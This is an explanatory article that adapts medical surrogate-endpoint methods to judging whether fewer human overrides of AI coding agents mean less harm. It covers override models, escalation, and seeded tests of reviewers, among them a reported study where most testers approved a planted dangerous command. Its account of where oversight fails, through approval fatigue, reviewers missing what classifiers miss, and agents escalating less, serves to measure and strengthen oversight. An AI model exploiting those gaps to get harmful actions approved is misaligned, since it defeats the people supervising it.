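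A true proportion cannot be negative or reach 435%. In the ovarian cancer trials, the estimate itself was 134%, which is hard to interpret as a proportion. It exceeded 100% because adjusting for progression changed the treatment's apparent effect on survival from helpful to slightly harmful.

Because the ratio divides by *β*, a small error in *β* produces a large error in the ratio when the treatment has little effect on the target outcome. MacCormick and colleagues note that the interval is wide unless the effect is more than four times its standard error, which few trials achieve. A newer definition in *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* compares patients' potential outcomes instead of regression coefficients, but it is still undefined when the total effect is zero.

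This is a serious obstacle for agent developers. If severe harm occurs once in 100,000 sessions and a new release halves that rate, the difference would reach four standard errors only after nearly ten million sessions with each release, old and new. Many releases presumably change the harm rate by much less than half.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

Buyse and Molenberghs argued that the proportion explained mixes up two separate properties of a surrogate. One is how closely the surrogate and the outcome agree in individual patients on the same treatment. The other is how the treatment's effect on the outcome compares with its effect on the surrogate, which they measured by the relative effect:

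$$RE = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

where *α* is the treatment's effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial, patients with early loss had about 18.5 times the odds of later loss, after adjustment for treatment, with an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. The relative effect was 0.94, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The trial had therefore established that early loss was a good warning for a patient, while leaving it very unclear how well the drug's effect on early loss would predict its effect on later loss.

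A larger trial would narrow the interval, but one trial gives only one pair of effects. Using it to predict the result of another trial assumes that the two effects always keep the same ratio. To check that assumption, Buyse and colleagues extended the method to many trials. For patient *j* in trial *i*, they modelled

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

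The *μ* terms are the average results without the new treatment, *α<sub>i</sub>* and *β<sub>i</sub>* are the treatment's effects in trial *i*, and the *ε* terms are what remains of the differences between patients. The two levels of association, in their simplest form, are

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \operatorname{corr}(\varepsilon_{Sij}, \varepsilon_{Tij})^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \operatorname{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2$$

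The individual-level and trial-level R² both run from 0 to 1. The individual-level R² is the share of variation in patients' outcomes within a treatment group that the surrogate accounts for. The trial-level R² is the share of variation in treatment effects on the outcome that treatment effects on the surrogate account for. In the two large ovarian cancer trials, the correlation between progression and survival in individual patients was 0.944, which gives an individual-level R² of 0.89.

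A high individual-level value does not imply a high trial-level value. Take fever as a surrogate for death from infection. In any hospital the patients with the highest temperatures tend to be the sickest, so fever predicts death well. Now suppose that researchers run six trials, three of antibiotics and three of drugs that only reduce fever (the numbers are invented):

| Trial | Extra fall in temperature | Deaths prevented per 100 patients |
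|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic A | 0.5 °C | 3 |
| Antibiotic B | 0.9 °C | 5 |
| Antibiotic C | 1.3 °C | 7 |
| Fever reducer D | 0.6 °C | 0 |
| Fever reducer E | 1.0 °C | 0 |
| Fever reducer F | 1.4 °C | 0 |

The trial-level R² is 0.02 across all six trials but 1 across the antibiotics alone. A regulator who knows only how far a drug lowers temperature can therefore predict almost nothing about how many lives it saves, even if temperature is an excellent guide to which patients are in danger. *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* allows for such differences between drugs by letting the relation between the two effects vary with the treatments a trial compares. An agent developer should likewise analyse new models separately from policy changes, at least at first. A new model may reduce overrides by preventing failures, as an antibiotic lowers temperature by treating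 the infection, while a rule that discourages staff from pressing "stop" reduces overrides without preventing failures, as a fever reducer lowers temperature without treating the infection.

CD4 counts helped doctors follow the course of HIV infection but had limited value for judging treatments, according to Buyse and Molenberghs. In stomach cancer, a collaboration pooled 20 trials with 4,069 patients and found that treatment effects on progression-free survival and overall survival were only moderately correlated, and it could not validate progression-free survival as a surrogate (Oba, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020). NICE, which advises Britain's health service on which treatments to fund, warns against relying on patient-level association alone (quoted in Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*).

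The main drawback of the trial-level method is that it needs many trials. *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* reports simulations in which the true trial-level value was 0.90. With five trials of 60 patients, the typical confidence interval ran from 0.40 to nearly 1. Increasing each trial to 300 patients raised the lower end only to 0.50. Ten trials of 100 patients gave an interval from 0.41 to 0.98. A developer with five or ten release comparisons should therefore expect a very uncertain estimate, even if its surrogate is good.

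Researchers with few trials can divide the large ones into smaller units. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they treated the hospitals in the two largest as separate units, which gave them 50 units in all. A developer could divide a release comparison by customer or engineering team. But every unit would test the same release, so even with fifty teams the developer would learn whether the relation holds across workplaces, but not whether it will hold for the next release.

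### The surrogate threshold effect

The German agency IQWiG, which assesses treatments for the country's health insurers, has proposed cut-offs for the trial-level R², but Weir and Taylor doubt that one value suits every context. R² is also hard to use in decisions, because it is unclear what a value of 0.7 implies about a particular drug. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposes a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the target outcome.

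Researchers first fit a line through the effects from past trials and use it to predict the effect on the outcome, $\hat\beta(\alpha)$, from an effect *α* on the surrogate. They then put a 95% prediction interval around the line. If positive numbers mean benefit, the threshold is the smallest *α* at which the lower end of the interval reaches zero:

$$\hat{\beta}(\alpha) - 1.96\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat{\beta}(\alpha)\big)} = 0$$

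where Var is the variance of the prediction.

Suppose past trials of blood pressure drugs suggest that each 1 mmHg of reduction prevents one stroke per 1,000 patients, with a margin of error of five strokes either way. A drug that lowers pressure by 3 mmHg should prevent about three strokes, but the interval runs from two extra strokes to eight fewer. A drug that lowers pressure by 8 mmHg should prevent between three and thirteen. The threshold is 5 mmHg, because the interval excludes zero only for larger reductions. In practice the margin varies with *α* and widens for effects far outside those in past trials.

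Even a very large new trial cannot remove this uncertainty. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) explain in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* that unless the trial-level R² equals 1, some prediction error remains however precisely researchers measure the effect on the surrogate. Similarly, a company with millions of sessions may know precisely that overrides fell by 12%, but if the threshold for predicting a reduction in harm is 30%, it cannot conclude that harm fell.

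### Principal stratification and causal necessity

Prentice's capture criterion also has a flaw that larger samples cannot fix. It compares patients on different treatments who have the same surrogate reading, but the reading comes after treatment begins, so these patients may differ in other ways, even in a randomised trial. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes the problem as a failure to account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

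Suppose 1,000 patients take a fever reducer and 1,000 take a placebo. In each group, 500 have a mild infection, which kills 2% of them, and 500 have a severe one, which kills 20%. Without the drug, all the severely ill patients and none of the others have a fever. The drug returns 300 severely ill patients to a normal temperature and does nothing else. Among patients with a normal temperature, 10 of 500 (2%) die on the placebo and 70 of 800 (8.75%) die on the drug. This comparison makes the drug look deadly, although 110 patients die in each group.

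In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification. Each patient has two potential surrogate readings, *S*(0) on the comparison treatment and *S*(1) on the new one. Principal stratification groups patients who have the same pair of potential readings and compares the treatments within each group. In the fever example, 500 patients in each arm would have a normal temperature either way, 200 would have a fever either way, and 300 would have a fever only without the drug. In each group, the death rate is the same on the drug and the placebo, so this comparison avoids the false alarm.

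Frangakis and Rubin then required causal necessity, which means that the treatment can change the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changes. For every reading *s*, outcomes among patients with *S*(0) = *S*(1) = *s* must have the same distribution under both treatments:

$$f\big(T(1) \mid S(0) = S(1) = s\big) = f\big(T(0) \mid S(0) = S(1) = s\big)$$

If rosiglitazone caused heart failure in patients whose blood sugar it did not change, it would violate this condition.

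Causal necessity alone is not enough. The fever reducer satisfies it trivially because the drug prevents no deaths, but fever is still useless for predicting the drug's benefit. Frangakis and Rubin therefore also required that the surrogate predict the outcome well in future studies. Gilbert and Hudgens's *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* expresses the idea as a surface that relates the treatment's effect on the biomarker to its effect on the clinical outcome.

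Nobody can observe both potential readings, because a patient takes either the drug or the placebo. This is less of a problem in some vaccine trials. People who have never been exposed to a virus usually have no antibodies against it without the vaccine, so researchers know *S*(0) and need only estimate *S*(1) for the placebo group. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, judged that the approach had not yet led to convincing applications, largely because the missing probabilities are hard to estimate.

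Agent developers have one advantage over doctors here because they can copy a software project and run two releases on the same task. But a reviewer who has watched the first run knows what might go wrong in the second, so each run needs a different reviewer. Differences between the reviewers then make the releases harder to compare.

### When the surrogate paradox can occur

*Criteria for surrogate end points*, the 2007 paper that defined the surrogate paradox, showed that a result like CAST's can occur even when a surrogate meets Prentice's capture criterion or the principal surrogate criterion. Even if the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, the treatment may not help.

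*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists another way the paradox can arise, besides the common causes and bypassing effects that Fleming and DeMets described. The treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients but harm others. A drug might lower blood pressure in many people with little risk of stroke and raise it in a few who are prone to strokes. Average pressure would fall while strokes increased. Similarly, an update to a coding agent could eliminate hundreds of overrides over formatting but add a few failures in work on live databases.

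Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule the paradox out. Let higher values of both *S* and *T* be better, and let *μ*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) and *μ*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) be the average outcomes of treated and comparison patients whose surrogate reading is *s*. The treatment's total effect on the outcome splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_T = E\big[\mu_1(S(1)) - \mu_0(S(1))\big] + \big(E[\mu_0(S(1))] - E[\mu_0(S(0))]\big)$$

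The first part is the difference in outcomes between treated and comparison patients with the same reading. It cannot be negative if treated patients do at least as well as comparison patients at every reading. The second part comes from the shift in the readings. It cannot be negative if the treatment shifts the whole distribution of readings upwards, not just the average, and if higher readings never go with worse outcomes in the comparison group. If all these conditions hold, the total effect cannot be negative.

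These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so breaking one does not prove that a treatment is harmful. Researchers can check both these conditions and the alternatives in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) against data. But Hsiao and colleagues point out that checking the conditions requires a study that measured the target outcome, and in such a study researchers can already see whether the treatment did harm. The conditions rule out the surrogate paradox in a new study that has only surrogate data if the relation between the surrogate and the outcome has stayed the same, but not otherwise.

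More recent methods estimate the risk instead of trying to exclude it. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on a model that uses past trials to estimate the probability of harm, given the effect on the surrogate in a new trial. If the model predicts that a drug will prevent four deaths per 1,000 patients, with a standard deviation of four, the probability that it actually increases deaths is 16%. If the model predicts eight fewer deaths with the same standard deviation, the probability is about 2%. The risk therefore depends on the size of the effects as well as on their correlation. Even a very strong trial-level association leaves some risk when the effects are small, such as when a release lowers overrides by 3%. The risk can also differ between kinds of patients, so an estimate from past trials may be too low for a new trial with a different mix of patients.

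Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, make weaker assumptions about the shape of the relation. They use several completed studies to estimate an average curve linking the surrogate to the outcome, and how much that curve varies between studies. They then generate hundreds of plausible curves for a new study, apply each one to the new study's surrogate readings, and count how often the treatment is harmful. They call the result the "resilience probability", although a high value means that the paradox is likely. When only one earlier study exists, researchers cannot estimate the variation between studies and have to choose a value for it themselves. A company with only one release comparison would have to do the same.

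### Translating the methods to AI agents

An agent developer can apply the same methods to overrides and harm. Lower values of both are better, so the developer should record effects as reductions.

| Medicine | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A new model release or a policy change, such as fewer permission prompts |
| Comparison treatment or placebo | The current release or policy |
| Patient | A session |
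| Trial | A randomised comparison of two releases or policies over the same period |
| Hospital within a trial | A customer or engineering team |
| Surrogate (*S*) | Overrides in the session |
| Target outcome (*T*) | Harm caused by the agent's actions in the session, including harm discovered later |
| Individual-level association | How well overrides in a session predict harm from that session |
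| Trial-level association | How well a release's effect on overrides predicts its effect on harm |
| Surrogate threshold effect | The smallest fall in overrides that predicts any fall in harm |
| Surrogate paradox | A release lowers overrides, fewer overrides usually go with less harm, and yet the release increases harm |

The translation is imperfect at the individual level. Overrides prevent harm, so they could predict it poorly from session to session even if releases that need fewer overrides cause less harm.

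All the methods need some sessions or releases in which the developer has measured both harm and overrides. Manyara and colleagues recommend that medical researchers consider collecting data on the target outcome even in trials too small to detect an effect on it, because later validation studies can pool the results. Developers should do the same in every release comparison. One comparison will rarely contain enough severe harm to support a conclusion on its own, but a developer that waits to record harm until someone questions the override count will have no past comparisons to pool.

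| Method | Data an agent developer would need |
|---|---|
| Prentice's criteria | One randomised comparison with overrides and harm linked by session, and enough harm to detect the release's effect on it |
| Proportion explained | The same, with an effect on harm more than four times its standard error |
| Individual-level association | Overrides and harm linked by session, with the release recorded |
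| Trial-level association | Overrides and harm from many randomised comparisons, preferably well over ten, with model releases and policy changes labelled separately |
| Surrogate threshold effect | The same set of past comparisons, plus the new release's effect on overrides |
| Principal stratification | Overrides and harm, plus an estimate of how many overrides each session would have had under the other release |
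| Probability of the surrogate paradox | Session-level overrides and harm from several past comparisons, plus session-level overrides from the new one |

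## How the number of overrides relates to harm

The number of overrides can rise whether harm is rising or falling, because an override is evidence of potential harm but also prevents it. Overrides and harm both rise if an agent attempts more dangerous commands while its supervisors stay equally careful. If the supervisors become more careful and the agent's behavior doesn't change, overrides rise but harm falls.

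### Three rates behind one count

A simple model shows how large these effects can be. It needs three rates:

- *p*, the failure rate, is the share of the agent's actions that are failures.
- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of failures that people override before harm occurs.
- *f*, the false override rate, is the share of harmless actions that people override.

Correct overrides make up a share *pc* of all actions. Harmless actions make up 1 − *p* of the total, and people override a share *f* of them, so overrides per action are

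$$O = pc + (1-p)f$$

Harm comes from the failures that nobody catches. If every correct override prevents the harm, then harm per action is

$$H = p(1-c)$$

The table applies both formulas to 100,000 actions by an invented coding agent.

| | Starting point | Better agent | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate *p* | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Catch rate *c* | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| False override rate *f* | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
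| Correct overrides | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| False overrides | 1,980 | 1,990 | 495 |
| All overrides | 2,580 (2.58%) | 2,290 (2.29%) | 695 (0.695%) |
| Harmful actions nobody stopped | 400 (0.4%) | 200 (0.2%) | 800 (0.8%) |

Overrides fall by only 11% when a better agent halves the harm, but by 73% when careless reviewers double it. A manager who saw only the override counts would mistake the carelessness for a large improvement and barely notice the better agent. *c* and *f* are both lower in the careless column because a reviewer who approves more readily will usually let through more of both the dangerous and the harmless actions.

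Even a known fall in overrides has several possible explanations. Each of these changes, made alone, takes the invented agent from 2.58% to 2.29%:

| What changed | Harm per action |
|---|---|
| Failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5% | 0.20%, down by half |
| False override rate fell from 2% to 1.71% | 0.40%, unchanged |
| Catch rate fell from 60% to 31% | 0.69%, up by nearly three quarters |

Collecting more sessions makes *O* more precise but does not help to choose between them, because there is still one equation with three unknowns. The company needs separate evidence about *c* and *f*, which it can get by testing its reviewers and checking their overrides.

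### When overrides track harm

Rearranging the formula for overrides gives

$$O = f + p(c-f)$$

If *c* and *f* stay fixed, and reviewers stop failures more often than harmless actions, overrides rise and fall with the failure rate. So does harm. Solving for *p* and putting the result into the formula for harm gives a straight line:

$$H = \frac{1-c}{c-f}\,(O-f)$$

The line does not pass through zero, because reviewers would still override a share *f* of a perfect agent's actions (2% in the example). Improving the agent in the example could therefore reduce overrides by at most 22%, from 2.58% to 2% of actions. A larger fall would mean that the reviewers had changed their behaviour, or that the work had changed in a way that provoked fewer false alarms.

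For overrides to fall roughly in proportion to harm, false overrides must also be few beside correct ones:

$$(1-p)f \ll pc$$

When only the failure rate changes, the percentage change in overrides is roughly the percentage change in harm multiplied by the share of overrides that were correct. That share is 23% in the example, so halving the harm barely changes the number of overrides. If the false override rate were 0.06% instead of 2%, about 91% of overrides would be correct, and halving the failure rate would cut overrides by 45%.

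This condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a failure and reviewers catch 60% of failures. If they also wrongly stop one harmless action in 17,000, they will produce about as many false overrides as correct ones.

Stable catch rates matter even when an agent has improved. If the failure rate halves from 1% to 0.5% but reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, overrides fall but harm stays at 0.4%.

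### Failed overrides and unequal harms

The model has so far assumed that every correct override works. But a test driver can brake before a collision and still hit the pedestrian. An override can also do damage of its own, for example if an engineer stops a database migration halfway and leaves the records inconsistent. Let *e* be the share of correct overrides that prevent the harm, and *g* the share of false overrides that cause some. Then

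$$H = p(1-ce) + (1-p)fg$$

With *e* at 90% and *g* at 1%, harm at the starting point rises from 0.40% to about 0.48%, while the override count stays the same. Logs may also include reversals that people made after the damage was done. A company should list these separately, because they are evidence that harm occurred, not that someone prevented it.

Failures also differ in how much damage they do. Give each kind of failure *k* its own rate *p<sub>k</sub>*, catch rate *c<sub>k</sub>* and cost *s<sub>k</sub>*. If correct overrides work again and false ones do no damage, overrides and expected damage per action are

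$$O = \sum_k p_k c_k + (1-p)f, \qquad D = \sum_k p_k(1-c_k)s_k$$

Suppose 990 of the invented agent's 1,000 failures would each take an hour to repair, and the other 10 would each take 1,000 hours. Reviewers catch 60% of each kind, so the failures they miss take 4,396 hours to repair. A new release then halves the number of minor failures and doubles the number of severe ones. Overrides fall by 11%, but the repair time for missed failures nearly doubles to 8,198 hours.

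This cannot happen if the mix of failures is stable. When each kind keeps a fixed share *q<sub>k</sub>* of all failures, the damage becomes

$$D = p\sum_k q_k(1-c_k)s_k$$

If catch rates are stable, everything inside the sum is constant, so damage is again proportional to the failure rate. But the mix will change if an agent improves mostly on easy tasks.

### Why escalations need their own term

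The number of escalations depends on the agent's own judgement of when to ask, as well as on how often it fails. Suppose the agent escalates a share *a* of its failures and *b* of its harmless actions before anyone else steps in. Escalations per action are

$$E = pa + (1-p)b$$

People can override only the actions that the agent did not escalate, so overrides become

$$O = p(1-a)c + (1-p)(1-b)f$$

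If people refuse a share *d* of the failures that reach them through escalation, and a refusal prevents the harm, then

$$H = p\big[a(1-d) + (1-a)(1-c)\big]$$

At the starting point in the example, the agent never escalated an action. A new release fails just as often but escalates half its failures and 1% of its harmless actions, and people refuse 90% of the escalated failures. Over 100,000 actions, this produces 1,490 escalations and 2,260 overrides. Total interventions rise by 45%, from 2,580 to 3,750, while the number of harmful actions falls by more than a third, from 400 to 250.

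The reverse change is more worrying. If the developer trains the agent to ask less often, interventions fall by 31% and harm rises by 60%, although the agent's failure rate and the reviewers' behaviour are unchanged. The agent is also least likely to ask about the failures it mistakes for safe actions.

Adding escalations to overrides can hide how often people overrode the system. In Utah's prescription pilot, escalations were more than four times as common as physicians' disagreements with the system's recommendations, so a combined total would have depended mostly on the developer's threshold for escalation.

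### When a medical outcome is a doctor's decision

Some medical outcomes resemble overrides because they occur only when somebody decides to step in. A well-known example comes from the FAME 2 trial, reported in *Fractional Flow Reserve–Guided PCI versus Medical Therapy in Stable Coronary Disease* (De Bruyne, Pijls and colleagues, 2012). The trial randomly assigned 888 patients with stable heart disease to medicines alone or medicines plus a stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open. All the patients had at least one narrowing that significantly restricted blood flow. Patients and their doctors knew who had received a stent.

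The main outcome combined death, heart attack and urgent revascularisation. Revascularisation counted as urgent if doctors restored blood flow to the heart with a stent or surgery during an unplanned hospital stay for chest pain. After about seven months, 12.7% of the patients on medicines alone had experienced one of these events, compared with 4.3% of those with stents. The gap was so large that the trial's safety board recommended ending recruitment early. The five-year figures come from Xaplanteris, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *Five Year Outcomes with PCI Guided*.

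| Patients with each event | Stent, 7 months | Medicines alone, 7 months | Stent, 5 years | Medicines alone, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| Heart attack | 15 | 14 | 36 | 53 |
| Urgent revascularisation | 7 | 49 | 28 | 93 |

Nearly all of the early difference came from urgent procedures. *Is FAME 2 a breakthrough for PCI in stable coronary disease?* (Sechtem, 2014) explains how awareness could have contributed. Patients on medicines alone knew they had a serious untreated narrowing. If they felt even mild chest pain, they would fear the worst and go to hospital, where a doctor who also knew about the narrowing would open it. In the model's terms, awareness may have increased the false override rate. *'Faith Healing' and 'Subtraction Anxiety' in Unblinded Trials of Procedures* (2018) named this problem "subtraction anxiety". According to Sensible Medicine's *FAME-2*,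 patients without a stent seek help for minor pain because they don't feel fixed, as patients with a stent do.

The reasons for the procedures partly fit this account. Doctors performed 26 urgent procedures on symptoms alone in the medicines group and 3 in the stent group. But another 23 patients in the medicines group and 4 in the stent group had a heart attack or signs of poor blood flow on a heart tracing. Sechtem accepts that this second difference was real, so awareness probably explains only part of the gap between the groups.

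Stents may have helped even though the numbers of deaths were equal. By five years, 51% of the patients who started on medicines alone had undergone a procedure to restore blood flow. Xaplanteris and colleagues point out that these procedures may have hidden a benefit of early stenting by preventing heart attacks in this group. The procedures counted against medicines but may also have made the results of medicines look better. Similarly, an override can count against an agent and also be the reason the agent caused no harm.

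A later follow-up, *Fractional flow reserve-guided percutaneous coronary intervention versus medical therapy* (2026), covered a median of 11.2 years. It used a win ratio, which compares each patient in one group with each patient in the other and puts survival ahead of less serious events. A ratio above 1 favours stents. The ratio was 4.57 for urgent procedures, 1.50 for heart attacks and 0.88 for death. The 95% intervals for heart attack and death both included 1.

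### How far awareness changes decisions

Awareness does not always distort such outcomes, so the result of FAME 2 can't be assumed to hold generally. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that concealed the treatment with trials that did not. For outcomes that depended on doctors' and nurses' decisions, such as readmission to hospital, it found no exaggeration on average in 29 meta-analyses. The ratio of the estimated effects was 1.01 (95% interval 0.84 to 1.19).

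Results differ in trials of surgery and similar procedures. *Placebo control and blinding in randomized trials of procedural interventions* (2024) matched blinded and unblinded trials of the same procedure. Benefits on outcomes that health professionals assessed were larger in the unblinded trials, and the placebo effect accounted for about 61% of the apparent benefit. The difference for deaths was not significant, but the estimate was imprecise.

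These results are compatible, since an average near zero can include large distortions in particular trials, and an assessment is not quite the same as a decision to operate. The size of the effect is something for an agent developer to test. Engineers may stop a release less often if they hear it is safer, or more often if they distrust it, and either could change the override count before the agent's behaviour changes.

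### What trialists do about it

FAME 2 counted only urgent procedures in its main outcome because doctors have more discretion over planned ones. It also had a committee confirm each event without knowing the patient's treatment. Such a committee can reject procedures that do not meet the definition, but as Xaplanteris and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot remove bias from the care that led to them. A panel that reviews overrides has the same limit. It can decide whether an engineer was right to stop an action, but it will not see the actions that a less suspicious engineer let through.

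Sechtem's remedy is a sham procedure, so that patients do not know whether they have a stent. Blinding is much easier with software. A developer can assign two releases at random and hide the version from reviewers, though reviewers may still be able to tell the releases apart by how the agents write.

Some clinical trials leave doctors' decisions out of the main outcome. FAME 3 compared stents with bypass surgery in 1,500 patients, and its five-year outcome covered death, heart attack and stroke. *Five-year outcomes of the randomised trial of fractional flow reserve guided PCI* (Mahadevan, 2025) quotes the trial's lead investigator, William Fearon, as saying that a repeat procedure "is a decision, not a hard endpoint". Doctors also differ in how readily they reopen a stent or a graft. Without repeat procedures, the event rates were 16% for stents and 14.1% for surgery, not a significant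 difference. Counting repeat procedures raised the rates to 25% and 18%, in favour of surgery.

There is a reasonable case for keeping urgent procedures in the outcome measure. De Bruyne and colleagues regard an emergency that sends a patient back to hospital as a treatment failure in itself, and most patients would presumably agree. Fewer overrides can also be valuable in themselves because they save engineers' time. A company that has shown only a drop in overrides should report it as saved labour.

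Rescue medication raises a related problem. EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, gives the example of a patient who takes an extra medicine during a blood pressure trial. The reading then reflects both the trial drug and the rescue, so a weak drug can look effective. Guidance from ICH (2020), which writes common standards for drug regulators, asks researchers to decide beforehand how they will treat such events. The choice depends on the question:

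| Question in a drug trial | Equivalent for an agent | Quantity in the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| How do patients fare with rescue available? | How much harm occurs under supervision? | *H* |
| How would they have fared without rescue? | How much harm would the agent cause alone? | *p* |
| How many either needed rescue or had the bad outcome? | How many actions led to an override or to harm? | *O* + *H* |

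A hospital that will keep its reviewers needs to know *H*, while a company that plans to remove them needs to know *p*. Estimating what would have happened without rescue is difficult. Fleming (2025) regrets that many trials now rely on such hypothetical analyses, which use events that occur after randomisation.

Counting rescues together with bad outcomes has an attractive property. Adding the model's first two formulas gives

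$$O + H = p + (1-p)f$$

The catch rate cancels out of *O* + *H* because each failure ends up as either an override or harm, but the sum still includes false overrides. When the hypothetical reviewers became careless, *O* + *H* fell by about half, from 2.98% to 1.5%, even though harm doubled. Counting only correct overrides fixes this. The total is then 1,000 failures both before the change (600 catches and 400 harms) and after it (200 catches and 800 harms). This makes it a sound measure of the agent, but it still gives a prevented data loss the same weight as a real one, so the company should publish the two parts as well as their sum.

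## Measuring how many failures people catch

Twenty correct overrides in a month could mean engineers caught 20 failures out of 21, or 20 out of 400. To estimate the catch rate, a company can run a seeded test, in which it places known dangerous actions among the agent's real ones and measures the share that engineers stop.

### How to run a seeded test

Seeded failures should be actions that the agent could plausibly take, preferably from the company's own incident log, because reviewers may notice an invented one only because it looks fake. Airports have this problem with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these composite images. The screeners judged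 that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who has learned to spot fakes may score well without being good at finding weapons.

Some seeds should also look harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever the script contains.

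Seeds should be rare, because frequent ones make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for an occasional T or O. Adding 50 screens that always contained a target raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another version, all the added screens contained the same letter, and the students got no better at finding the other one. A company that seeded one prompt in ten with a deletion command would therefore overestimate how many deletions its engineers catch, and learn little about how often they catch leaked passwords. One seed per thousand prompts is enough for a mid-sized firm, since 200 engineers who each answer 100 prompts a day would see a total of 100 seeds in a working week.

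Reviewers can know that tests happen, but they should not know when. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, has had both headquarters staff and local airport staff run the same undercover tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for Congress, found that local testers recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than headquarters testers did in three successive six-month periods. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often recognised the test bag because officials always used the same one. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, described an earlier check in which a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports. At most of them, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. An AI company should likewise have people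 outside the reviewers' team run its tests.

Approving a planted failure must not cause damage. The simplest method is to change only the text the reviewer sees, so that approval runs the agent's original, harmless command. The software should also hide a refusal from the agent, which would otherwise change its plans for no reason. Somebody should tell the reviewer soon afterwards that the failure was planted, so that they don't waste time investigating it. The company should leave planted failures out of its override count.

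For each seed, the company should record the reviewer's response, the severity of the action, and how many prompts the reviewer had already answered. It also needs the refusal rate for harmless prompts, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. One TSA office writes its rules for excluding data before a test begins, so nobody can drop results to reach a desired figure. For example, it excludes officers who have already faced the same item.

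The catch rate needs a confidence interval. If reviewers stop 14 of 100 seeded failures, the 95% interval runs from 8.5% to 22%. Separate rates for minor and severe failures, or for the start and end of a session, require about 100 seeded failures in each group.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a seeded test of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used a special test environment, not their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

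Only 143 testers (13.6%, 95% interval 11.6% to 15.8%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused almost 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People were therefore more likely to miss the commands that the classifier also missed. A company with such a filter should test its reviewers on failures that the filter misses, because reviewers will seldom see any others.

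Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the software chose at random when to show the command, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. But the decline fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many actions in a row stop paying close attention.

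In real use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused clearly dangerous commands hardly more often than ordinary users refuse commands of any kind. If a company's engineers behave the same way, their override count will barely change when the agent becomes more dangerous.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through reflexively. The rate alone can't establish this, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, also warns against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse. But people can reject a plan because they want something else,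 so this rate doesn't measure how many failures they catch either.

The testers had nothing at stake, which probably lowered their catch rate. In laboratory searches, people notice rare targets more often when finding them earns extra reward, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger effect than reward. An engineer with a live database to lose would presumably read more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have raised the rate. It is also unclear how skilled the testers were. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them "developers".

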